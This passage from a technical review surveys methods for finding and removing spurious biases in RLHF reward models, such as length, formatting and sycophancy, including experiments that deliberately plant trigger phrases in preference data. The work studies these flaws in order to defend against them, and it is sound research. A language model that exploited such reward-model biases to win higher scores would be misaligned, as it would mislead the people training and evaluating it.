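where m is the difference between the two scores. If the scores are already equal, training on the tie changes nothing. A difference of 0.7 gives 0.34 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. Under further assumptions about how the ties vary, picking those with the largest differences gives the greatest expected reduction, to a first approximation, of any rule that looks only at scores. To make their ties, however, Moya and colleagues rewrite a response with a known transformation of the spurious feature. Somebody therefore has to name the feature, which RRM avoids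 by borrowing answers.

In the main experiment, RRM raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions and fell by 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to label data for training a chatbot. The table compares the results with those for ODIN, the earlier method that targets length alone. The length-controlled win rate measures wins against GPT-4, statistically adjusted for length.

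| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 |

RRM made the answers much shorter without any mention of length in training. But ODIN, which names only length as a bias, achieved over three quarters of RRM's gain in win rate and did slightly better on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations. The ties made little difference, so most of RRM's benefit must come from pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. These pairs may simply make the reward model rely more on the prompt.

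In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data and used each to pick the best of 8 or 64 drafts, some of which had the phrase. RRM picked drafts with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. A fixed opening phrase is ideal for this method because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

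Sycophancy is a much harder case because agreement depends on what the user said, so it disappears when the answer is paired with another prompt. RRM would then treat agreement as part of what makes an answer suit its prompt, and could even strengthen the preference for it. The same problem arises with some of the biases in *OffsetBias*, such as obeying a request inside the user's text. But RRM can preserve a preference for lists where the user asked for one, which a blanket penalty on lists can't do.

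*RRM* has also prompted other forms of augmentation. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, which uses an explicit causal graph to guide how it generates and labels new answers.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

An older family of methods comes from image and text classification. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. It can get 95% right using only the ground. Its mistakes will be the cows on sand and the camels on grass, the same examples that show why the ground is unreliable.

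Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains a first model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. If 950 photos show animals on their usual ground and 50 are exceptions, giving each exception a weight of 19 makes the two groups count equally, so the ground no longer predicts the animal.

Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues published in 2020, trains two models side by side. The first has a loss function that emphasises examples it already finds easy, so it leans heavily on the shortcut. The second gives each example the weight

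loss of first model / (loss of first model + loss of second model)

An example that is hard for the first model but easy for the second gets a weight close to 1.

GEORGE and EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) look for groups of examples instead of individual mistakes. GEORGE clusters the first model's internal representations within each class, which may put cows on sand in their own cluster. It then trains a second model to improve on whichever cluster that model currently handles worst. EIIL looks for the split of the data on which the first model's predictions are least consistent, meaning that the same prediction is right much more often in one group than in the other. It then trains a second model to rely on patterns that hold in both groups.

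None of these methods needs labels for the ground in its training data, but later evaluations showed that they mostly still relied on labels elsewhere. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that Just Train Twice and EIIL still choose their settings by accuracy on the worst group in a validation set, which must therefore have group labels. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports the same of Learning from Failure. These settings matter a great deal because they determine how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its mistakes.

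Without those labels, the results can be poor. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares several methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, without group labels for validation. Many methods that infer groups did worse than plain training, although the paper's own method did better. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, also finds that such methods still need a small labelled set, and that improving accuracy on the worst group often lowers average accuracy. Choosing a method is also hard, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) that the best methods on one benchmark did badly on another. Formal results also limit what any method can infer about groups without further assumptions.

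There seems to be no published test of Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure or EIIL on preference pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) comes close, because it also reweights training pairs and retrains. It estimates how extra weight on each Skywork pair would change the reward model's loss on each part of RM-Bench, then calculates the weights that should produce the desired changes. The parts of RM-Bench differ in how style relates to quality, so the choice of benchmark determines which bias the method targets.

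Many of the labels in preference data are wrong or disputed, which is rarely a problem with labels for cows and camels. Suppose the better answer is longer in 900 of 1,000 pairs and shorter in the other 100, and annotators pick the worse answer a fifth of the time. A first model that always picks the longer answer will disagree with 260 labels. The shorter answer was really better in only 80 of these pairs, and the annotator made a mistake in the other 180.

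Multiplying the weight of those 260 pairs by about 2.85 makes the longer answer win exactly half the time, as intended. A second model with access to both quality and length would learn to ignore length if trained on the original data. Trained on the reweighted data, it would learn to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers 74% of the time, because annotator mistakes in favour of short answers now count almost three times as much as mistakes in favour of long ones. If the annotators had made no mistakes, the same procedure would not have introduced this bias.

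Some researchers treat badly fitted pairs in the opposite way. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranks pairs by preference strength, which is how much higher, on average, several trained reward models score the chosen response than the rejected one. Training on the weakest 20% of pairs made the reward model worse, and flipping their labels improved it. Just Train Twice would have given many of the same pairs more weight. Either treatment can be right, depending on the pair, but a reward model's error doesn't show which one to use.

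RRM partly avoids this difficulty. It also uses a first model's errors to select pairs, but it filters only the new pairs, whose labels come from a rule rather than an annotator.

### Using the reward model to find its own failures

REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method, creates new examples of a reward model's mistakes instead of looking for them in the data. It uses the reward model to guide the writing of two kinds of responses that the same model will misjudge.

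To produce a good response with a low score, they start with a language model that has learned to write preferred answers. At each step they take its most probable next tokens and choose the one that minimises

reward of the text so far − α · log(probability of the token)

The first part steers the text towards a low reward and the second keeps it fluent. Pathmanathan and Huang print a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens, but they say they want fluent text. To produce a bad response with a high score, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and maximise the reward plus the fluency term.

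They do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best (those with the lowest loss), because they expect these pairs to influence it most. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* gives some reason to look there, since it found that a reward model trained on the strongest preferences learned surface patterns. A new response counts as a failure only if a good response scores below the original rejected one or a bad response scores above the original chosen one. REFORM adds these failures to the data with the correct order and trains a new reward model.

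The experiments used HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a safety dataset. REFORM increased the number of training pairs by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 on HH-RLHF, whereas RRM needed 340,296. To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang measured how far the reward model's accuracy dropped when they altered the test responses in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words.

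On average, accuracy dropped less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, although capitalisation was a partial exception. The version of Pathmanathan and Huang's paper for ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, reports an average improvement of 35–45%. The abstract doesn't define this figure, but it probably means that the drop shrank by that proportion, not that accuracy rose by 35–45 percentage points.

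Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set has 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance.

The method's weak point is its assumption about which new responses are good and which are bad. A language model that usually writes good answers may write worse ones when steered towards a low reward, and the reward model would then be right to give them low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang checked samples with GPT-4 and Gemini. They suggest that people could label the new pairs in practice, but they used the generated labels directly to save money.

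REFORM also finds failures without explaining them, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. To find out whether the reward model overrates repetition or politeness, someone still has to read the examples and work out what they have in common.

### A direct comparison with labelled debiasing

Li and colleagues compared InfoRM with DIR in a rare test of training with and without bias labels on the same data. For their sycophancy experiment, they planted a phrase in training examples. They tested nine settings, varying how many examples had the phrase and how often it was in the chosen response. The table gives accuracy when the worse response had the phrase.

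| Examples with the phrase | Phrase in the chosen response | Ordinary training | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 84.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 70% | 83.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 70% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 70% | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Average of all nine settings | | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.0% |

Without any bias labels, InfoRM achieved about three fifths of DIR's average gain. It also beat DIR in one of the nine settings on this test, and in four of nine on responses without the added phrase. These results are better than one would expect from the theoretical objection to compression.

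In the first row, however, the phrase is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't predict the winner and there is no planted bias to learn. InfoRM still gained 3 points and DIR gained 6. Both methods therefore seem to improve the reward model in ways that have little to do with the phrase, and one can't attribute the full gains in the other rows to removing sycophancy.

After reinforcement learning with reward models meant to correct length bias, DIR had a clearer lead over InfoRM. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's benchmark average rose from 62.83% to 66.20% with DIR, but was 62.80% with InfoRM. Most of that gap comes from TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark on which InfoRM scored 30.6% and DIR 55.9%. Averaged over the other eight benchmarks, InfoRM scored 66.8% and DIR 67.5%. The lead is more convincing for a second language model, whose average went from 55.68% to 55.34% with InfoRM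 and to 59.25% with DIR. DIR stayed almost 4 points ahead on that model even without TriviaQA.

DIR's developers ran these comparisons, and InfoRM's results depend on the choice of β. Even so, InfoRM did no better than the untrained starting point on either model. If a developer already knows that length is the problem and can easily label it, there is little reason to expect general compression to fix it.

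### What a developer can check

Li and colleagues object that compression can't guarantee the removal of any given bias, because nothing in the objective refers to it. The objection applies to the other label-free methods too. RRM, for example, isn't designed to remove a bias toward flattery in particular, so a reward model trained with it could still overrate flattery even if the method worked as designed.

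Defenders can reply that removing named biases guarantees nothing about the biases nobody named. When Shinoda and colleagues penalised length, for example, exclamation marks became more common. A method that reduces ten biases by a third each, even if nobody knows which ten, could do more good than one that eliminates only length bias.

This reply is fair, but the experiments don't yet support it. Researchers have tested label-free methods mostly on biases that were already well known, such as length, a stock phrase or repeated text. These methods have an advantage only on unfamiliar biases, and someone has to discover those biases before researchers can test the methods on them.

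Label-free methods also have settings to choose, such as β in InfoRM or the filter in RRM. Developers of image classifiers needed group labels to choose such settings. Miao and colleagues offer a partial substitute for those labels. They cluster the trained language model's responses in InfoRM's compressed representation and measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model. They then multiply each distance by the cluster's size and add up the results to get an index that needs no list of biases. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index rose sharply between steps 600 and 700, as outlying responses appeared.

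A developer can use the index to tell when to stop training or change β. The index can't identify which feature went wrong, and it would probably miss an increase in lists, because the starting model's responses already contain many.

A developer who trains without labels can still test for named biases afterwards. This takes far less work than labelling the training data, since Bharadwaj and colleagues needed only 100 questions per bias. If the developer finds that one bias has survived, they will probably have to remove it by name, because raising β or adding more borrowed answers affects everything the reward model has learned.

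## Can the data alone tell a bias from a real preference?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, and in every pair the longer answer is also the more accurate one. Annotators picked that answer 900 times. If a reward model adds a to an answer's score for being more accurate and b for being longer, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on a + b and is lowest when that sum is ln 9, or about 2.2. A reward model that scores only length therefore fits the labels exactly as well as one that scores only accuracy. The network will learn whichever is easier, and length is very easy to learn. Real data are less extreme, but Li and colleagues point out that people usually prefer detailed answers and that detail takes more words.

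The developer then collects 100 more pairs in which the longer answer is the less accurate one, and annotators choose the longer answer in 60 of them. Now b − a should be ln(60/40), or about 0.4, which gives b ≈ 1.3 and a ≈ 0.9. Annotators respond to both features, and more strongly to length. (Coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time, so a careful developer would want more than 100 pairs.)

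Well-chosen pairs can therefore solve the statistical problem of finding out what annotators respond to, but they don't show whether a reward model should give length a weight of 1.3. Annotators may have found that the longer answers explained more, or they may have taken length as a sign of effort without reading closely. A developer might respect the first motive and not the second, but both produce the same 60 choices. Whether to reward length is a question of values, so collecting more pairs would not answer it.

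### What unlabelled features can't settle

A hidden variable is **identifiable** if the observed data, under stated assumptions, determine it, apart from harmless relabelling such as a change of units. In the first 1,000 pairs, a + b is identifiable, but a and b individually are not.

The problem is worse if nobody has told the model that "length" and "accuracy" are the features to consider. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a dataset without labels. Suppose accuracy and length vary independently across answers, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

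u = (accuracy + length) / √2 and v = (accuracy − length) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. Any process that produces text from accuracy and length can be rewritten as one that produces the same text from u and v, so a method that uses only the text can't tell which description is right. Locatello and colleagues prove that the same holds for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, because there are always infinitely many alternative descriptions in which every new factor mixes all the old ones.

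The proof covers only independent factors, though the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. They say the task may still be feasible in practice, because real data can have structure that methods could exploit by making suitable assumptions. But in their experiments with more than 12,000 models trained on seven image datasets, the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

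The sparse autoencoder that Movva and colleagues used gets around the theorem by assuming that only a few features are active in each pair. That may be a sensible assumption about how features occur, but it doesn't help identify which of them are wanted.

Preference data also have labels, which this theorem doesn't consider. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that labels alone aren't enough either. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, and spurious if its relationship to the label can change with the conditions. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. Their example has two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and two environments of equal size:

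- In one possible world, X₁ causes the label and matches it 75% of the time. X₂ is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- In another possible world, X₂ causes the label and matches it 85% of the time. X₁ is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Once the environments are pooled, the two worlds produce identical data. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Yet a model should rely on X₁ in one world and X₂ in the other. A developer who knows which environment each example came from can easily identify the invariant feature, because its reliability stays the same across environments.

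Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured images of digits, making shape the invariant feature in one dataset and colour in the other. EIIL, which infers groups without environment labels, scored 67.2% on test images when shape was the invariant feature and 17.8% when colour was. A method given the environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. They also prove that, in general, any such dataset has an alternative explanation with different invariant features.

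Preference data differ from this example in that the responses exist before the label, so the label can't make a response long. But something unmeasured, such as how much care went into an answer, could make it both longer and better, which leads to much the same ambiguity.

Side information can replace environment labels if it meets two conditions. It must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known. And for every spurious feature, the side information must allow a split of the data in which the feature's relationship to the label differs between groups. Lin and colleagues prove that their method fails without both conditions. In one experiment, a model was trained to recognise smiles in photos where gender was a spurious clue. With one other attribute as side information, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With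 seven attributes it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for a method that used the gender labels.

For preference data, the side information could be which dataset a pair came from. If annotators in every dataset favour longer responses, splitting by dataset won't expose that bias. And if one group of annotators likes an informal tone while another dislikes it, as on LMArena and PRISM, tone will look spurious even though both preferences may be real.

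### When a stand-in for the bias is available

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two positive results. The first assumes that the developer observes a stand-in S for the bias, such as response length or the presence of a certain phrase. It also assumes that an invertible function turns hidden variables into text. The variables that depend statistically on S count as spurious, and the rest, which are independent of S, count as bias-free.

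The main assumption is that S has a rich enough effect on the spurious variables that any event depending on them is more probable at one value of S than at another. Under this assumption, if a model reproduces the joint distribution of text and S while keeping part of its representation independent of S, that part recovers the bias-free variables up to an invertible transformation. It therefore holds all the information in the bias-free variables and none from the spurious ones. The hidden variables may influence one another, and a yes-or-no label is enough for S.

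This guarantee depends on how the theorem defines "spurious". In the first 1,000 pairs, accuracy correlates with length. If S is length, accuracy depends on S, so it counts as spurious and the method removes it. Under the theorem, the method removes everything connected with the named bias, even a quality such as accuracy.

Ng and colleagues tested this case with small, older language models (BERT to read the text and GPT-2 to reconstruct it). On simulated data, the recovered variables and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in the training data, then changed that proportion in the test data. In the worst test setting, their reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 49% for random scores. In another test, the positive shoe reviews in the training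 data mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. The worst-case accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for ordinary training. The separation helps, but 60% is a poor score for telling positive reviews from negative ones, so the method is still some way from practical use.

### Using several annotators instead

The second theorem drops the stand-in and uses differences between annotators. Annotator k gives a response the reward

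R_k = W_k · Z_k + noise

where Z_k contains the hidden features that this annotator uses and W_k the weights. Suppose one annotator responds to accuracy, clarity and length, another to accuracy, clarity and lists, and a third to accuracy, clarity and flattery. All three use accuracy and clarity. The theorem says that the data identify the information in these two shared features, again up to an invertible transformation.

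The earlier example of the mixed features u and v shows roughly why. Describing the preferences of an annotator who ignores length takes only one of the original features, accuracy, but both u and v. If different annotators ignore different things, the original features give the description that uses the fewest features per annotator. The differences among annotators thus provide information that unlabelled text lacks.

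The theorem has several assumptions:

- Each annotator's reward is linear in the hidden features.
- The features vary enough across texts, and the weights vary enough across annotators, for neither to be confined to a smaller space. With ten hidden features, there must be ten linearly independent sets of weights.
- Annotators who use the same features don't all weigh them in a fixed pattern, such as valuing clarity exactly twice as much as accuracy.
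- The distribution of each reward determines its parameters, which is true of normally distributed noise, for example.

A hidden feature can be a complicated function of the text, such as "uses a list where a list helps", so linearity is less restrictive than it sounds. But the theorem is stated for numerical rewards, and preference pairs record only which response was chosen.

In a corollary, Ng and colleagues add two more conditions under which the shared features are exactly the bias-free ones. Every annotator must use every bias-free feature, and no spurious feature may be used by all of them. They acknowledge that a spurious feature used by all annotators would be indistinguishable from a genuine one.

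All the experiments in the paper use a stand-in for the bias, and no one seems to have tested the second theorem since. So far, only the proof supports the claim that several annotators can replace bias labels.

### Three cases that strain the corollary

The most obvious problem is a bias that every annotator shares. If they all like longer answers at least a little, the corollary's second condition fails and the method keeps length as a genuine preference. This is likely to happen with length, and a less visible case could be the effect of stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise. Annotators who work under the same conditions may share that effect, and quality checks based on agreement wouldn't detect it.

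The method can also discard a value that only some annotators hold. Suppose three of ten annotators notice when medical advice omits a dangerous drug interaction, and the other seven don't know enough to notice. The method treats the three annotators' preference for the warning as a bias because the others don't share it, although most developers would side with the three.

Annotators, including those of Community Alignment, disagree about formatting, but the method still keeps it as a shared feature unless at least one annotator is completely indifferent to it. The theorem depends only on whether an annotator's reward uses a feature, not in which direction, so people who like lists and people who dislike them both count as using formatting. The reward model trained afterwards will probably reflect the majority's preference.

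A single annotator who ignores a feature is thus enough to remove it from the shared set, so adding annotators can shrink that set but never enlarge it. A common bias may well survive with five annotators, but among 3,000, somebody probably never checks facts, and the method would have to discard accuracy. A developer could instead keep the features that 95% of annotators use, but the theorem doesn't cover this, and the developer would have to decide how many people must hold a value before it counts.

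It is also hard to show that somebody is indifferent. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports 3,603 annotators with a median of 67 comparisons each, which is a lot for public preference data. But Movva and colleagues found the contrast between prose and lists in only 16% of the pairs, so a typical annotator would see it about 11 times, too few to distinguish indifference from a mild liking.

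Annotators aren't always consistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistencies are. A model with one fixed set of weights per person would have to treat all 44 cases as noise.

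### The part that all annotators share

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, work out exactly how much disagreement between annotators can settle about a feature that the developer has already named. They extend DPO, which needs no separate reward model, by giving each annotator k a bias θ_k:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k · d)

Here d is 1 if only A has the named feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise.

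Suppose three annotators prefer a list to equally good prose by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 on the score scale. Lists may be worth nothing, in which case the annotators' biases are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, or they may really be worth 0.7, in which case the biases are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both explanations give every vote the same probability. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity always exists, so the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases but never the average.

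Even the differences between annotators are identifiable only if shared comparisons link the annotators, directly or through others, and those comparisons differ in the named feature. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two PRISM annotators rated the same item, so PRISM doesn't meet this requirement.

The developer therefore has to decide how to treat the average. By default, Ferrara and colleagues attribute it to bias, so that the trained model shows the feature about as often as before training. Ng and colleagues' corollary counts a feature as genuine if all annotators use it. If all annotators like length, the first method would try to remove that preference and the second would keep it, and more votes of the same kind could not show which was right.

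Ferrara and colleagues first tested their method on a bias they had planted in favour of answers signed with certain names. Ordinary DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while their method held it to about 55%. The right result was clear here because a signature doesn't affect an answer's quality.

Ferrara and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real annotators. Ordinary DPO lengthened the same model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens on average, and their method limited them to between 335 and 341. They acknowledge that the token count can't show whether their method limited length by the right amount, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Before this training, they had tuned the starting model on the responses most annotators chose, and any tendency toward longer answers that it learned then would remain.

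A developer can set a target, such as an even split between men's and women's names, instead of accepting the starting model's rate. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest estimating the average from a few judgments by annotators known to be unbiased. That would work well for names, but for length someone would first have to decide what an unbiased annotator would prefer.

### What can supply the missing information

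Work on image classifiers shows that a search for biases easily goes wrong when nobody has specified which attribute the model is meant to use. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) looks for the change to an image that most alters a classifier's prediction. For a gender classifier, that change is from male to female, which is not a bias. Li and Xu therefore supply the intended attribute in advance and penalise the search for returning it, and a person interprets whatever the search finds. For a reward model, the intended attribute is quality, which is much harder to supply.

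Calling part of a network "causal" doesn't provide the missing information either. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the representation into a causal and a non-causal part. It predicts the reward from the causal part alone and trains the other part to contain nothing that predicts the reward. If length predicts the labels, this training pushes length into the causal part.

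The developer has to get the information from somewhere else, and each source requires an assumption:

| Source | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Several annotators | Biases differ from person to person, and real values don't |
| Several datasets | Biases change from one dataset to another, and real preferences don't |
| Counterfactual pairs | The rewriting changed only the feature in question |
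| Annotators' stated reasons | People know and report why they chose |
| A stronger judge model | The judge doesn't share the bias |
| A written policy | It covers the case, and different readers apply it alike |
| Human review | The reviewers notice the problem and have the right to rule on it |

Comparing annotators and datasets costs the least if the developer already has the data, but it can't reveal a bias that they all share. Counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one feature, are the best way to separate the effects of features that usually occur together. If annotators prefer the longer of two answers that differ only in length, accuracy can't explain the choice, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are right to prefer the longer answer.

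Asking annotators for their reasons helps with both problems. An annotator who writes "it covered the side effects" wasn't choosing length for its own sake. Hwang et al. (2026) report in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a reward model trained with such reasons was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed. But an annotator who likes a long answer because it looks thorough may sincerely write that it was thorough.

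A judge model, a policy and human review address the question of values directly, because each adds a judgement that the original labels don't contain. The developer then has to justify relying on that judgement.

### Who should decide

Developers have a good case for letting annotators decide which patterns are real preferences. Developers collect preferences because they can't write down everything that makes an answer good. If they overrule annotators whenever they dislike a pattern, the reward model will learn the developers' taste, despite the large budget spent on annotation. People who choose answers with headings may find them easier to read, and a developer who treats this as a formatting bias could make the product worse for them.

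However, people choose quickly between two answers and may not endorse the overall pattern in their choices. Someone can pick the flattering answer every time and still not want an assistant that flatters. Annotators also aren't responsible for the results. When LMArena's users voted for unsafe answers over refusals, few developers would have felt obliged to follow the vote.

Deferring to annotators also means choosing which annotators to defer to. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, but their labels ranked the six language models being compared in the same order. The choice of annotators therefore matters for a reward model, which learns from the individual pairs, even though a developer who checked only the ranking would conclude that it makes no difference.

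Ferrara and colleagues call the division between bias and quality a normative choice and say that it should involve the people it affects. The developer could involve annotators by showing them the pattern in their own choices. In the opening example, the developer could tell them that they preferred longer but less accurate answers in 60 cases out of 100, and ask whether an assistant should favour such answers. Their replies would be new evidence about values. A developer who uses that evidence assumes that considered opinions deserve more weight than quick choices, and that annotators can speak for users. The developer can skip this step for a feature like triple spacing, which probably nobody would defend. Length and formatting are harder to judge because some people do want longer or more formatted answers.

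## Are the discovered features real, and do they drive the preference?

Before asking whether a discovered pattern is a bias, a developer needs to know whether the pattern exists at all. Suppose a method reports that answers with headings win more often. The finding could be wrong in any of four ways:

| Error | What really happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance finding | Headings won more often in this sample by luck, and the method noticed because it checked hundreds of features | Correct for the number of features checked |
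| Wrong description | The feature responds to technical topics, and a language model described it as "uses headings" | Use the description to predict the feature's values on held-out pairs |
| Companion feature | Annotators like long answers, and answers with headings tend to be longer | Hold length fixed statistically |
| Unused feature | Annotators do favour headings, but the reward model never learned to | Change only the headings and see whether the score moves |

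Passing one test says little about the others. With 100,000 pairs, for example, a companion feature will easily pass any correction for chance.

### Chance findings

Suppose a method tests 100 candidate features, none of which has any effect on preferences. At the usual 5% level, about five of them will look significant, and the chance of at least one false discovery is over 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each feature must be significant at the 0.05% level. This keeps the chance of any false discovery at about 5%.

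The stricter threshold also discards real features. In the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, lists won about 65% of the time. If lists won 65 of 100 pairs, the p-value (the chance of a split at least that uneven if annotators were indifferent) would be about 0.35%. That would be convincing for a single test but would miss the Bonferroni threshold for 100 candidates.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% × rank / number of candidates. The largest p-value below its limit passes, along with all smaller ones. If the tenth smallest of 100 p-values is 0.4%, the first ten features pass, because the limit at that rank is 0.5%.

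Both corrections require counting every candidate tried. A search that refines its candidates on the same data has in effect tried many more than it finally tests, which is why Wang and colleagues retested their finalists on new prompts. Under BiasScope's looser rule, nearly half of all candidates with no real effect would pass by chance.

### Descriptions that don't fit

*What's In My Human Feedback?* checked a feature's description by comparing the feature's values with a language model's marks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the same check in *Position*.

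A description that does well on this check may still fit texts that don't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such cases in an autoencoder with about a million features. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

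Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain why some failed to activate a feature. Human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of those that succeeded. In early trials, adding a written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attribute to descriptions that are too general.

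A feature described as "refuses the request" may respond to only some refusals. A developer who used its values as bias labels would miss the others, and the reward model could keep scoring those as before. Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders more for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built on the language model's own representations. Once developers have identified a bias, training a separate classifier to label it may work better.

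### Descriptions that a program can run

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) avoid most of this problem by writing each candidate as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They designed the method for text classifiers. Their main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had already documented shortcuts that classifiers can learn from this data, such as predicting a contradiction when the second sentence contains a negative word.

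The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns with code for each. This gave 625 candidates.
2. A second language model checks the code against the description, GPT-4o repairs it where necessary, and the program merges duplicates. This left 172.
3. Fisher's exact test checks whether each pattern goes with a label, using 70% of the examples and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Patterns that pass must pass again on the other 30%. The program then groups overlapping patterns and keeps the ten with the best scores.
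4. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern suggests the wrong label. If the classifier gives that label unusually often, it may be using the pattern.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

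The limit of ten patterns was set in advance, so others may also have passed the statistical tests. All ten passed the screening, and the final step confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, another small language model. Three patterns that BERT relied on had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same data, so analysing the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

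One pattern failed for both models despite having the strongest link to a label. It combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10, meaning the odds of the label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that a model may not use a pattern even when it correlates strongly with a label. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing two of the patterns that passed. The test had only 27 distinct examples and, they estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so it leaves open whether the models use the pattern.

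In a control experiment on film reviews, words such as "terrible" predicted the label well, but rewriting reviews to remove them hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 patterns tested counted as ones the model used. The rewritten reviews had to remain negative, so BERT could still use whatever else made them negative. This suggests that the final step doesn't confirm every strong correlation, though the experiment covered only one model and one training run.

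A person also checked 100 of the rewritten examples from MNLI and a dataset of online comments. The original label was still correct for 94, and the pattern was gone from 98.

### RewardBench 2 without a reward model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench 2. They didn't test any reward model, so the results describe the benchmark's own chosen and rejected responses. The table lists some of the patterns they found.

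| Subset | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The prompt concerns personal information and the response has a refusal phrase | chosen | 161 |
| Safety | "Sorry" or "apologies" | chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headings | chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |
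| Precise instructions | None of 95 candidates | | |

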